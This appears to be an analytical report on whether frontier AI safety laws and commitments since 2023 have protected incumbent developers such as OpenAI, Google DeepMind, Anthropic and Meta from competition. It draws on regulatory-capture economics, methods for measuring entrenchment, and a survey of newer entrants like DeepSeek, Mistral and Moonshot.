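# Have frontier AI safety rules entrenched incumbent developers? The evidence since 2023

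## What is the claim that AI safety rules protect incumbents?

Frontier AI safety rules are laws, codes and formal commitments that require the developers of the most capable AI models to assess, reduce or disclose severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the time. The incumbents are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, which were already frontier developers in mid-2023, when governments began to give the subject serious attention. The entrants, which came near the frontier later, include DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Moonshot. Critics say the rules entrench the incumbents, meaning that the rules give these four companies lasting protection from competition that they would not otherwise have. They argue that newcomers, unlike established companies, cannot afford to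 comply.

The argument took its present form in May 2023. On 16 May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for regulation of his industry before a US Senate subcommittee. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he wanted a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also wanted models to pass safety tests before release and independent experts to conduct audits. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where to set the threshold, Altman said the amount of computation used in training would be the easiest measure, but he would rather define it by what a model can do. Brookings noted that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar call soon afterwards.

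Altman himself raised part of the objection at the same hearing. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the perils of an agency, Altman cited a burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who testified beside him, warned of rules that do nothing for safety and "just keep out the little players". Senator Josh Hawley said that the interests an agency is supposed to regulate usually end up controlling it.

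Other critics were harsher. In AIwire's *Altman's Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023), Alex Ratner, who runs the AI company Snorkel, called Altman's licensing proposal self-serving and said it would reserve AI for a chosen few. The day after the hearing, the economist Joshua Gans wrote that it was about as classic a restriction on entry as one could find. In July, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance of models would concentrate power and probably fail to make anyone safer.

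The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made both complaints in June, in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models, and that it would be unenforceable because the cost of training a model of any given capability keeps falling. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the best openly available language models, could be trained for under $1 million. The two complaints are somewhat in tension, because if licensing worked for only a few years, until too many people could afford to train such models, it might protect incumbents for only that long. They are most consistent if licensing stops newcomers who obey the law but not those who ignore it.

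The licensing idea had defenders outside OpenAI and Microsoft. Florian Douetteau, chief executive of the software company Dataiku, said in the AIwire article that unprecedented technology called for unprecedented government involvement. The fullest early defence was *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a group of 24 that included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and spread quickly, so self-regulation would not be enough, and it treated licensing as one option. It also conceded that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies, and that regulators who depend on industry for expertise may come to share industry's view. To address these risks, it proposed stronger powers against abuse of market dominance and early input from academia and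 civil society.

### How a rule could keep rivals out

Suppose a rule requires every frontier developer to write a risk framework, run evaluations and file reports, and compliance costs the same each year whatever the developer's size. If this fixed compliance cost were $10 million (a figure chosen only for the arithmetic), it would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company with sales of $10 billion, and 20 per cent for one with sales of $50 million. Investors in the smaller company would expect a lower return, and some would decline to fund it. Fewer rivals would reach the market, so the incumbents would keep their margins and the customers they would otherwise have lost. An Econlib essay on Altman's proposal describes this last step, in which OpenAI could keep its profits up through government limits on entry instead of constant, costly improvement of its product.

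A compliance cost *F* protects incumbents only if it meets two conditions. It deters an entrant only if *F* is greater than *E*, the yearly profit the entrant expected before the rule. It leaves an incumbent better off only if *F* is less than *A* − *B*, where *A* is the incumbent's profit if the entrant stays away and *B* is its profit if the entrant arrives. A cost that is small compared with what entrants hope to earn deters nobody and just takes money from every developer, including incumbents. We can therefore conclude little from the existence of a compliance cost without comparing it with these profits.

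A licence is a stronger instrument, because an agency can refuse or delay it however much money the applicant has. Gans described another way licensing could help incumbents. A successful startup must either get a licence or sell itself to a company that already has one, and the difficulty of getting a licence lowers the price it can ask. He compared this with biotechnology, where small firms often sell to pharmaceutical companies that know how to deal with the US drug regulator. Axios (2023) reported that some people feared licensing would shut out open-weight models first. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of these models, and a decentralised project has no central body to apply for and hold a licence.

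In response, Altman proposed a threshold below which startups, researchers and open-source projects would face lighter rules. Anderljung and colleagues similarly expected rules aimed at a few very large models to help smaller companies, which could build applications on those models with more confidence.

These exemptions protect companies that build on frontier models or train smaller ones. They do much less for a company trying to become a frontier developer, which has to cross the threshold where the rules apply in order to compete. Much of the debate calls both kinds of company "small firms", but an exemption that helps one may be useless to the other.

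### The economics behind the claim

The critics were applying a theory that the Chicago economist George Stigler set out in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits from it, contrary to the usual assumption that regulation exists to protect the public. American oil refiners, for example, were powerful enough to ask for cash but obtained import quotas instead, because new refiners would have entered to claim a share of any subsidy. Stigler concluded that an industry with political power will seek control over entry. He cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and federal control of deposit insurance, which had cut the rate at which new banks opened by 60 per cent.

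This idea is now called "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase. The term now means that an industry, or part of one, shapes rules for its own benefit and against the public interest. A rule could shelter incumbents and still serve the public interest if it prevented enough harm.

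Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, which is evidence against the simple version of the claim that AI safety rules protect incumbents. Under the oil quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 per cent. Lawmakers who exempt small AI developers, or set lighter duties for them, are similarly favouring small firms.

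Stigler mostly treated an industry as a bloc, whereas the theory of raising rivals' costs, which Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out in 1983, deals with conflict between firms in the same industry. A firm may support a burden on the whole industry, itself included, if the burden hurts its competitors more. The firm can benefit even if its rivals stay in business, because higher costs make them produce less or charge more, and its gain from that can exceed its own added costs. This theory fits AI better than Stigler's does, because the accusation against OpenAI was that it would accept a real cost for a relative advantage.

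The economist Bruce Yandle supplied the third idea, also in 1983, under the name "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers liked the bans because they removed the legal competition for a day. Neither group had to deceive or even talk to the other. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in 2023, using Prohibition as his example, in remarks that Fortune (2023) reported. People who sincerely fear AI were the Baptists in his telling, and companies that stood to profit from regulation were the bootleggers. (Andreessen's firm invests in startups, so he had a stake in the matter as well.)

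On this account, a supporter's sincerity is a poor test of whether they would gain from a rule. Marcus told the senators that Altman's fear of the risks was plain to anyone sitting next to him. Marcus may well have been right, but OpenAI could still have gained from a licensing law. A supporter's financial interest also does not show that the rule would do what the supporter hopes.

### Wanting, shaping and gaining

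Critics often conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that incumbents wanted the rules, that incumbents shaped them, and that the rules protected incumbents.

Incumbents disagreed about licensing from the beginning. Altman and Smith asked for it, but Google and IBM told the US government in 2023 that they preferred to rely on existing agencies, and IBM warned that licensing would be "an enormous obstacle", according to Axios. OpenAI's position also changed. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and Fortune (2025) judged the testimony very different from his first.

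Companies' influence over the content of rules need not make the rules stricter. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about what capture would look like. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of them named agenda-setting as a channel of influence. These are opinions about a risk and do not measure what companies achieved, but they show how easily the word "capture" can mislead. A company that influences a law by weakening it also lowers the compliance costs that were supposed to keep its rivals out.

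Sam Peltzman, a student and later colleague of Stigler's, made a similar distinction between how regulation begins and how it operates. In an essay that the blog Conversable Economist (2022) discusses, he noted that industries often resist new regulation, as they did the environmental and safety laws of the 1970s, but gain influence once it exists. Rules can also favour large firms unintentionally. His examples were drug approval and the American bank reforms of 2010, whose administrative costs large firms bear more easily than small ones.

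A rule can protect incumbents even if they fought it and lost. A rule they wrote themselves may not protect them if entrants can bear the cost of complying. Lobbying records therefore cannot show whether frontier safety rules have entrenched incumbents. Answering that question requires comparing competition under the rules with what it would have been without them.

The theory remains popular. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that laws written for particular technologies tend to entrench incumbents, because a few large companies have much to gain from shaping them while the costs are spread thinly across everyone else. He draws on legal history and theories of politics, which give reason to expect entrenchment in AI but don't show that it has happened.

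### Which rules applied, and from when

The table lists the main American and European rules aimed at frontier models. Most use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a duty applies. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

| Rule | Scope | Threshold | First day of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | Seven companies at first, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta among them; testing before release, security, sharing of risk information | No compute figure; models more powerful than those of the time | Announced 21 July 2023; never legally binding |
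| Executive Order 14110 | Developers had to report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the US government | 10^26 operations (lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Signed 30 October 2023, with reporting to start within 90 days; revoked 20 January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Documentation and copyright duties for providers in general; risk assessment, risk reduction and incident reporting for "systemic-risk" models | Systemic risk presumed above 10^25 FLOP | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
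| California SB 1047 | Safety plans, shutdown capability and liability for developers of very large models | 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million | None; the governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Transparency and incident reports from all frontier developers; published risk frameworks from large ones | 10^26 operations; "large" means revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 |
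| New York RAISE Act | Close to SB 53, with faster incident reporting and a register of large developers | 10^26 operations; "large" means revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2027 |

Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* lists several differences between the two state laws. California allows 15 days to report a serious safety incident, while New York allows 72 hours. New York also exempts universities' academic research and charges large developers a share of the cost of running its register. New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

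None of these rules creates the licence that Altman proposed and his critics attacked. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to publish and report, and as Gluck notes, neither explicitly orders any specific test. New York forbids a large developer to operate without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details. This filing requirement is much weaker than the airline board's power to keep every newcomer out. The claim that these laws entrench incumbents therefore has to rest mainly on compliance costs, a weaker mechanism than the licensing that alarmed people in 2023.

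In both states, a well-funded newcomer can train a model above 10^26 operations and still avoid the heavier duties as long as it and its affiliates have combined revenue of no more than $500 million. The European threshold is ten times lower and has no revenue test. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* reports that fears for European developers such as Mistral nearly derailed the Act. The law firm also points to a gap that could favour followers. Under the European Commission's guidelines, when a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", a technique known as distillation, the teacher's training does not count towards the student's total. A follower could then come close to a leader's capabilities and remain below the threshold.

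Very little of this was binding before August 2025. For the two years after Altman's testimony, American developers had voluntary commitments and, for about a year, a duty to report to the government. Europe's duties for general-purpose models then applied for twelve months before the Act's enforcement framework became active, and as of December 2026 New York's law has not taken effect. Changes in competition before August 2025 can hardly have resulted from complying with these statutes, but they could reflect the expectation of them. Gans suggested in 2023 that open discussion of licensing might by itself discourage entry. If he was right, the effect should show up in who tried to reach the frontier during those two years and who gave up.

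## What would count as evidence of entrenchment?

Evidence of entrenchment has to show that incumbents are safer from competition than they would have been without the rules. A change over time is not enough to show this. Suppose the incumbents' combined market share fell from 90 to 70 per cent while a rule was in force. If it would have fallen to 50 per cent without the rule, the rule still protected 20 points of their share. Researchers can't observe this counterfactual share, so they have to estimate it.

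The protection also has to last. If paperwork delays an entrant's model by two months and the entrant then wins the customers it wanted, the rule has cost the entrant money but has not entrenched the incumbents.

Regulatory capture is harder to prove than entrenchment. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) require a falsifiable account of the public interest, evidence that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest, and evidence that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. They reject Stigler's advice to infer a law's purpose from its effects, and quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter in the same book, criticises most studies for showing only a correlation between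 an agency's decisions and the industry's wishes.

Showing entrenchment does not require proof of intent, but it does require a baseline, and the right one is no rule. In *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, published in The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese imagines an industry whose lobbying cuts its regulatory costs from tens of billions of dollars to billions. The industry is better off than it would be under the stricter rule, but worse off than it would be with no rule.

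### Entry, exit and the follower gap

The most direct indicator is how many developers reach the frontier and how many drop out. Covarrubias, Gutiérrez and Philippon (2019), in *From Good to Bad Concentration*, use a standard model of how many firms a market can support. In simplified form:

*N* = *mS* / (*rK* + *f*)

Here *N* is the number of firms, *S* is the industry's yearly sales, and *m* is the share of sales left after the direct cost of serving customers. *K* is the one-off cost of entry, *r* is the yearly return investors need on it (including compensation for the risk of failure), and *f* is each firm's yearly fixed cost. Firms keep entering until their profits just repay the cost of entry.

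With invented figures of $60 billion for *S*, 0.5 for *m*, $20 billion for *K*, 0.25 for *r* and $1 billion for *f*, the market supports five firms. A safety rule that costs each firm $50 million a year lowers *N* to 4.96, which is hardly a change. To lower it to four, the rule would have to cost each firm $1.5 billion a year. A $6 billion rise in the cost of the chips needed for entry would also lower it to four, and a researcher who only counted firms could not tell the two causes apart. (The model treats all firms as identical, so it leaves out the extra weight of a fixed cost on small ones.)

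Exits also provide some evidence. In the model, fiercer competition leads to more failed entries and higher profits for the survivors, whereas higher barriers lead to fewer entries and fewer exits. Many AI startups could therefore fail even in a healthy market. It would be more worrying if no firms entered or left. Covarrubias and his co-authors also measure the chance that one of an American industry's four largest firms drops out of the top four within five years. It fell from about 35 per cent in the 1980s to about 25 per cent by the time they wrote. Frontier AI has not been a regulated industry long enough to produce a comparable figure.

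Entry should also respond to expected profit. NBER's *The Economics and Politics of Market Concentration* explains this with Tobin's q, the ratio of firms' market value to the book value of their assets. A high q means investors expect large profits relative to the cost of entry, so new firms should appear. Gutiérrez and Philippon (2019), in *The Failure of Free Entry*, found that this response had disappeared across American industries by the 2000s, and blamed lobbying and regulation. If very high valuations did not attract new frontier developers, we could infer that some barrier existed, but not which one.

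Entry counts can also mislead because they depend on where one draws the frontier. A startup that an incumbent buys disappears from the count just like one that fails, and a challenger that investors decide not to fund never appears in it. The counts also lag, since a company that reaches the frontier this year may have raised its money and ordered its chips two years ago.

The follower gap responds faster. It is the time from a leading model's release until a rival matches it on the same tests. But followers can train for the tests and leaders can keep their best models private, and both make the public gap look smaller than the real one. A follower that learns from a leader's outputs may also stay close behind without being able to overtake. Rules could also narrow the gap by delaying leaders' releases, without making their rivals any stronger. The useful comparison is between followers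 that a rule covers and followers that it does not. If only the covered ones fall behind after the rule takes effect, compliance is a plausible cause. If all of them fall behind, the price of computation is a better explanation.

### Concentration

Economists often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared shares of all firms in a market:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

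Each *s* is one firm's share in per cent, so a monopoly scores 10,000. If three firms hold 60, 20 and 20 per cent, the index is 3,600 + 400 + 400 = 4,400. If a new firm then takes 20 points from the leader, the shares become 40, 20, 20 and 20, and the index falls to 2,800. If the new firm instead takes all 20 points from one of the smaller firms, the index stays at 4,400, even though one of the three firms has been replaced.

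Under the US Department of Justice's merger *Guideline 1*, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. Even a market split equally among five frontier developers would exceed that threshold, with a score of 2,000.

A high HHI does not always mean weak competition. In *Macroeconomics and Market Power* (2019), the economist Chad Syverson contrasts two models. In one, firms sell an identical product and compete by choosing how much to produce. The average margin, as a fraction of the price, equals the HHI (with shares written as fractions) divided by the elasticity of demand, the percentage fall in purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, the fall in the HHI from 4,400 to 2,800 (0.44 to 0.28 in fractions) would cut the average margin from 22 to 14 per cent of the price.

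In Syverson's other model, firms sell differing products and some have lower costs. When customers become more willing to switch, they move to the low-cost firms, and the high-cost firms close. Concentration rises, but margins fall and customers benefit. The surviving firms still make more profit because they sell so much more. The AI market may work this way for customers who can switch models by changing a line of code. Covarrubias and colleagues conclude that concentration is a valid measure of market power only when barriers to entry or mergers are causing it. Even then, the barrier in AI could be the cost of chips rather than safety rules.

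Plotting prices against market concentration (the HHI) would not help. *On the misuse of regressions of price on the HHI* (Miller, Berry and colleagues, 2022) explains that supply and demand determine both, so the slope does not measure the effect of concentration on prices.

Concentration also looks too low if the market is defined too widely, and too high if it is defined too narrowly. Covarrubias and colleagues found that in American manufacturing industries with heavy imports, the share of the eight largest firms rose by 6.7 percentage points after 1997, but by only 1.6 points once they counted imports. Leaving Chinese developers out of the AI market could exaggerate concentration in the same way. Revenue figures also leave out people who run open-weight models on their own computers, because they pay the developer nothing.

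### Prices and margins

Market power, in the textbook sense that Syverson uses, is a firm's ability to influence its price, and usually to keep it above marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit). For an AI developer, that is mostly the cost of the computation needed to answer one more query. If rules protect incumbents, the gap between their prices and marginal costs should widen.

A price well above the cost of answering a query doesn't by itself show entrenchment, because the developer also has to recover the large upfront cost of training the model. A developer could charge three times the cost of answering a query and still lose money. The law and economics blog Truth on the Market (2023) notes that prices exceed marginal cost even in a perfectly competitive market if firms have fixed costs.

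Accounting can also distort margins. Covarrubias and colleagues looked at American manufacturers after 2001, when China joined the World Trade Organization and competition from Chinese imports increased. The profits of the more exposed firms fell. But their ratio of sales to the cost of goods sold, a common stand-in for the margin, appeared to rise, because they moved spending towards research, advertising and other overheads that the ratio leaves out. An AI company that spent more on research and less on each query could likewise report a better gross margin while its position got worse.

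Falling prices would not rule out entrenchment either. Better chips and algorithms lower the cost of any given capability, so prices could fall quickly even as the market became less competitive. Entrenchment would mean that prices fell more slowly than they would have with more rivals.

### Compliance costs and avoidance

Comparing compliance costs with entry costs helps test whether compliance is expensive enough to entrench incumbents. In the five-firm example, each firm spends $6 billion a year on entry and operation, so a $50 million compliance bill adds less than 1 per cent. The same bill adds 50 per cent for a follower that enters cheaply and spends $100 million a year, a difference that an industry average would hide.

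A small share is reassuring but does not prove that a rule is harmless, because legal budgets leave out the cost of delay. If a review delays a model by a month in a fast-moving market, the lost sales could exceed the company's legal spending. Entrants may also accept a large share if they expect still larger profits, so a large share alone does not prove entrenchment.

Some developers delay a model or feature in a regulated place, or never offer it there. These withheld releases are easier to see than abandoned plans, but their cause is often unclear. Privacy, copyright and competition law can all delay a release, and a company campaigning against a rule has a reason to blame that rule. If an incumbent keeps a model out of Europe, European customers have less choice, but the incumbent's rivals there face less competition. Withheld releases therefore support the entrenchment claim only if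 entrants withhold more than incumbents do.

A developer may also keep a model just below a compute threshold to avoid the duties above it. This would be good evidence that the rule had changed a decision, but weaker evidence of entrenchment, because a developer with a more efficient training method might compete well from below the threshold. Some developers will also be near the threshold by chance, or because they couldn't afford more compute.

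The indicators are most useful when a rule and a rival explanation would produce different results.

| Indicator | If rules entrench | If other barriers entrench | If nothing does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry and exit | Entry falls among developers the rule covers, soon after it binds or becomes likely | Entry falls among all developers as chips and capital become dearer | Entrants keep arriving and the leaders change |
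| Follower gap | Widens for covered followers only | Widens for all followers | Stays level or narrows |
| HHI | Rises in regulated markets after the rule | Rises everywhere, whatever the rule's date | Falls, stays level, or rises because customers prefer one product |
| Prices and margins | Incumbents' profits after training costs rise where the rule applies | The same profits rise everywhere | Margins only repay training and other fixed costs |
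| Compliance cost as a share of entry cost | Large, at least for entrants with small budgets | Small compared with computation and staff | Small, and entrants can afford the rest |
| Withheld releases | Entrants stay out of regulated places more than incumbents do | Releases depend on computing capacity more than on borders | Few releases differ by place, or incumbents withhold as much as entrants |
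| Staying below a threshold | Entrants gather just below it after the rule appears, and lose customers as a result | Entrants stop at many different levels | Developers cross it without slowing |

Economists can disagree even when they have a full set of indicators and decades of data on hundreds of industries. Covarrubias and colleagues combined data on exit, prices, productivity, investment and leader turnover. They concluded that growing efficiency explained much of the rise in American concentration in the 1990s, and that barriers to competition explained it after 2000. Syverson reviewed the wider literature in the same year and thought the case for a large general rise in market power was still unproven.

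### Isolating the effect of a rule

Three research designs can, in favourable conditions, separate a rule's effect from everything else that happened at the same time.

**Difference-in-differences** compares the change in a regulated place with the change over the same period in an unregulated one. In an invented example, entrants offered 90 per cent of their new models in Europe within a month of launch before a European rule, and 60 per cent afterwards. In a country without the rule, the figure fell from 90 to 80 per cent. The estimated effect is the 30-point fall in Europe minus the 10-point fall elsewhere, or 20 points. To test for entrenchment, a researcher would repeat the calculation for incumbents. If the estimated effect on them was also a 20-point fall, the rule reduced supply without favouring them, but if it was only 5 points, the rule reduced entrants' share by 15 points more.

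The method assumes that both places would have followed the same trend without the rule. Researchers usually check whether their trends were similar before the rule took effect. In the study of Chinese imports, for example, the number of firms moved similarly in the more and less exposed industries until 2000, then diverged.

Researchers studying frontier AI can't easily find an unregulated place to use as a comparison. Developers sell much the same model around the world, so a company that changes its testing to satisfy European rules also changes it for customers in India. If a rule affects the regulated place and the comparison place equally, the estimated difference between them is zero, however large the rule's effect.

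There are also only about a dozen firms to study. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes that a regulator approve frontier models before release, counts the small number of models as an advantage because the regulator could examine each one, but small numbers are a serious handicap for statistical analysis. Suppose an average of two entrants a year reach the frontier, each independently of the others, and a rule cuts that average to one. The chance of seeing exactly one entrant in a given year is about 27 per cent without the rule and 37 per cent with it. A year's data would therefore barely reveal that the rule had halved the rate of entry.

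The record under binding rules is shorter than the time a frontier developer can take to raise money and build a data centre. As of December 2026, Europe's duties for general-purpose models have applied for sixteen months and been enforceable for four, and California's SB 53 has applied for eleven months.

**Bunching** analysis looks for more cases than expected just on the favourable side of a threshold. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, distinguishes kinks, where the slope of the available choices changes, from notches, where the level jumps. A compute threshold is a notch, because crossing it by a single operation triggers a whole set of duties. A researcher fits a smooth curve to the number of models at each level of computation, leaving out the region around the threshold. The curve then gives an estimate of how many models that region would normally contain. If it implies three models just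 below 10^25 FLOP and there are seven, the excess is four. Bunching should also leave a shortage just above the threshold.

Bunching estimation works best on large sets of administrative records, such as tax returns. A few dozen models are too few to estimate a reliable curve, and outsiders often have to estimate a model's training computation, with errors that may be wider than the range being studied around the threshold. *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* (Marx, 2018) shows that standard methods can find bunching that is not there when each observation depends on the previous one. Developers' models do depend on their predecessors, and a company whose training runs grow each year will pass through the range just below the threshold on its way up. Marx recommends following the same subjects over time. For AI, that would mean checking whether a developer's training runs stopped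 growing at the threshold or passed it later. A company that abandoned frontier development would be missing from the data, although its departure might be the rule's most important effect.

**Event studies** use share prices to measure how news changes a firm's value (MacKinlay, 1997, *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*). The researcher predicts a share's return from the movement of the wider market and treats the difference between the actual and predicted return as the effect of the news. Chicago Booth's *How Eugene F. Fama Has Left His Mark on Industrial Organization* notes that a rule that limits firms' market power should lower their value, while one that reduces competition might raise it. If investors had expected SB 1047 to entrench incumbents, incumbents' shares should have fallen and entrants' shares should have risen when California's governor vetoed it in September 2024.

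This method works only if the news surprises investors. Lee (2024) builds that condition into a proposal for regulators to run such studies while they are still writing a rule. Suppose a law is worth $10 billion to a company and investors already think it 80 per cent likely to pass. Its passage then adds only $2 billion to the company's market value. For a company worth $2 trillion, that is 0.1 per cent, far too little to distinguish from ordinary daily movements. Binder (1985), in *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data*, tested 20 major changes in American regulation since 1887 and found that share price data had little power to detect their effects, largely because investors had anticipated the announcements.

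Share prices are harder to use as evidence of entrenchment in AI than in other industries. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when lawmakers were deciding on SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and neither did most entrants. Google and Meta did, but they earned most of their money from advertising. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, for example, uses the share prices of other firms to study the European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. A rise in an incumbent's share price would also be ambiguous, because investors might just be relieved that a law was weaker than they had feared.

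### Why entry before a rule binds says little about the rule

People who doubt that the rules have entrenched incumbents often point to the companies that have reached the frontier since 2023. Their arrival is evidence against entrenchment only to the extent that it would have been less likely if the rules did entrench incumbents.

Take the hypothesis that a particular rule will deter entrants once it binds, and start with a probability of 50 per cent. Suppose several companies reach the frontier before the rule takes effect. If the hypothesis is false, let the probability of seeing this be 80 per cent. If it is true, the probability should be only slightly lower, say 70 per cent, because some investors may have stayed away in anticipation. These numbers are illustrative. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the hypothesis is:

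(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.35 / 0.75 ≈ 47 per cent

The observation has moved the estimate by three points. Suppose instead that several companies reach the frontier after the rule has applied to them for some years, and that the probability of this is 60 per cent if the hypothesis is false and 20 per cent if it is true. The estimate would then fall from 50 to 25 per cent. Someone who began at 80 per cent would fall to 78 per cent after the early entries, or to 57 per cent after the later ones instead.

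The 70 per cent figure depends on how strongly one thinks expectations deter entry. If Gans was right that talk of licensing could discourage entry by itself, and the effect was large, early entry would be less likely under the hypothesis. With 40 per cent in place of 70, the estimate falls from 50 to 33 per cent. If a critic claims that fear of regulation was already keeping investors away in 2023, the entries of the next two years are therefore fairly strong evidence against that claim. They count for little against a critic who blames only the cost of compliance.

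A rule can also be in force without binding anyone. *Certified Safe* noted in August 2024 that the reporting duties under Executive Order 14110 applied to no existing model, because none had passed the compute threshold. So a company that reached the frontier that summer had not shown that it could bear those duties. Similarly, an entrant that stays below SB 53's revenue limit gives us little evidence about whether entrants could bear the heavier duties that apply above it.

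If incumbents already held most of the market before a rule took effect, their market share is poor evidence that complying with the rule protects them.

### Findings that should change minds

The case that the rules entrench incumbents would be weaker if new companies crossed both the compute and the revenue thresholds, complied for several years and kept taking customers from the incumbents. If challengers that gave up blamed the price of chips in their internal records and never mentioned compliance, the rules probably weren't the reason they gave up. The case would also be weaker if the follower gap moved in the same way for covered and uncovered developers, or if compliance, including delay, cost even the smallest serious challenger only a trivial part of what it expected to earn.

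If a well-funded entrant cancelled a larger training run and its board papers from the time gave the new duties as the reason, that would be evidence of entrenchment. One such case would show that the rules can hold back a competitor, though not that they had changed the market. Several cases, followed by higher incumbent profits in the places with the rule, would be much stronger evidence. So would a pattern in which entrants left a regulated market, incumbents took over their customers, and the entrants returned when the government relaxed the rule. Shortages of chips or capital would be unlikely to produce that pattern unless they happened to start when the rule took effect and ease when it was relaxed.

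## Who has reached the frontier since 2023?

At least six developers besides the original four have released models close to the best public ones since mid-2023. Most did so before any binding frontier rule applied to them. Several other well-funded companies gave up in the same period, citing financial and strategic reasons, not legal ones.

The table lists the six in order of arrival. "Near the frontier" has no agreed cut-off, so here it means that a model scored close to the best public models of its day on widely used tests.

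| Developer | Founded | Backing | First model near the frontier | Frontier safety rules at that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | April 2023 | Venture capital; later ASML, a maker of chip equipment | Mistral Large, February 2024 | None binding |
| DeepSeek (China) | July 2023 | High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund | R1, January 2025 | None |
| xAI (US) | March 2023 | Elon Musk and outside investors; part of SpaceX since February 2026 | Grok-3, February 2025 | US reporting duty during training, revoked before release |
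| Alibaba's Qwen team (China) | Parent company 1999; first Qwen model 2023 | Alibaba | Qwen3-235B, July 2025 version | None; Europe's duties began eight days later |
| Moonshot (China) | March 2023 | Venture capital and Alibaba | K2 Thinking, November 2025 | Europe's general duties, probably not those for systemic-risk models |
| Amazon (US) | Parent company 1994; first language models of its own 2023 | Amazon | Ergo, December 2026 | Europe's duties; California's if Amazon has trained any model above 10^26 FLOP |

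Some of these companies had also made voluntary promises. Amazon signed the White House commitments in July 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Amazon, Mistral, xAI and 13 other companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks.

Few of the six resemble the small newcomer that critics of licensing had in mind. Alibaba and Amazon are among the world's largest companies, and Musk could raise billions on his reputation. DeepSeek, Mistral and Moonshot are closer to typical startups, although DeepSeek had a hedge fund's money and chips from the start.

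### How the entrants got there

People who doubt that entry is difficult usually cite DeepSeek. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured a model's lag by counting the days between the first time a public proprietary model scored as high and the release of the model's weights. By this measure, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind the best American models, when the company was 18 months old.

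DeepSeek's R1 shows that a new developer could still reach the frontier after 2023. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of safety rules, because none of them applied to it. The American reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that a later version of R1 took about 4 × 10^24. President Trump revoked the order that created this duty on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. Europe's duties for general-purpose models took effect six months later.

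DeepSeek did face regulation at home. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, which in practice means getting approval before launch. These rules mostly concern content, so they fall outside this report's definition of safety rules, but they are closer to a licence than anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. China still produced more entrants than any other country. This is some evidence that approval requirements don't always shut newcomers out, though Chinese developers also benefited from the near absence of American rivals in their home market.

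Moonshot has since come closer to the leaders than DeepSeek did. In November 2025, Moonshot's K2 Thinking scored 145.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests. OpenAI's o3, by then almost seven months old, scored 147.3. Moonshot's K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July 2026, according to Raschka. Analysts said K3 could narrow China's gap with the US to weeks, Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*.

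K3.1 Pro followed in October. The testing company Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). No earlier model with published or promised weights had come so close to the top of that ranking. Moonshot has had trouble serving its customers, though. Three days after unveiling K3, it stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*).

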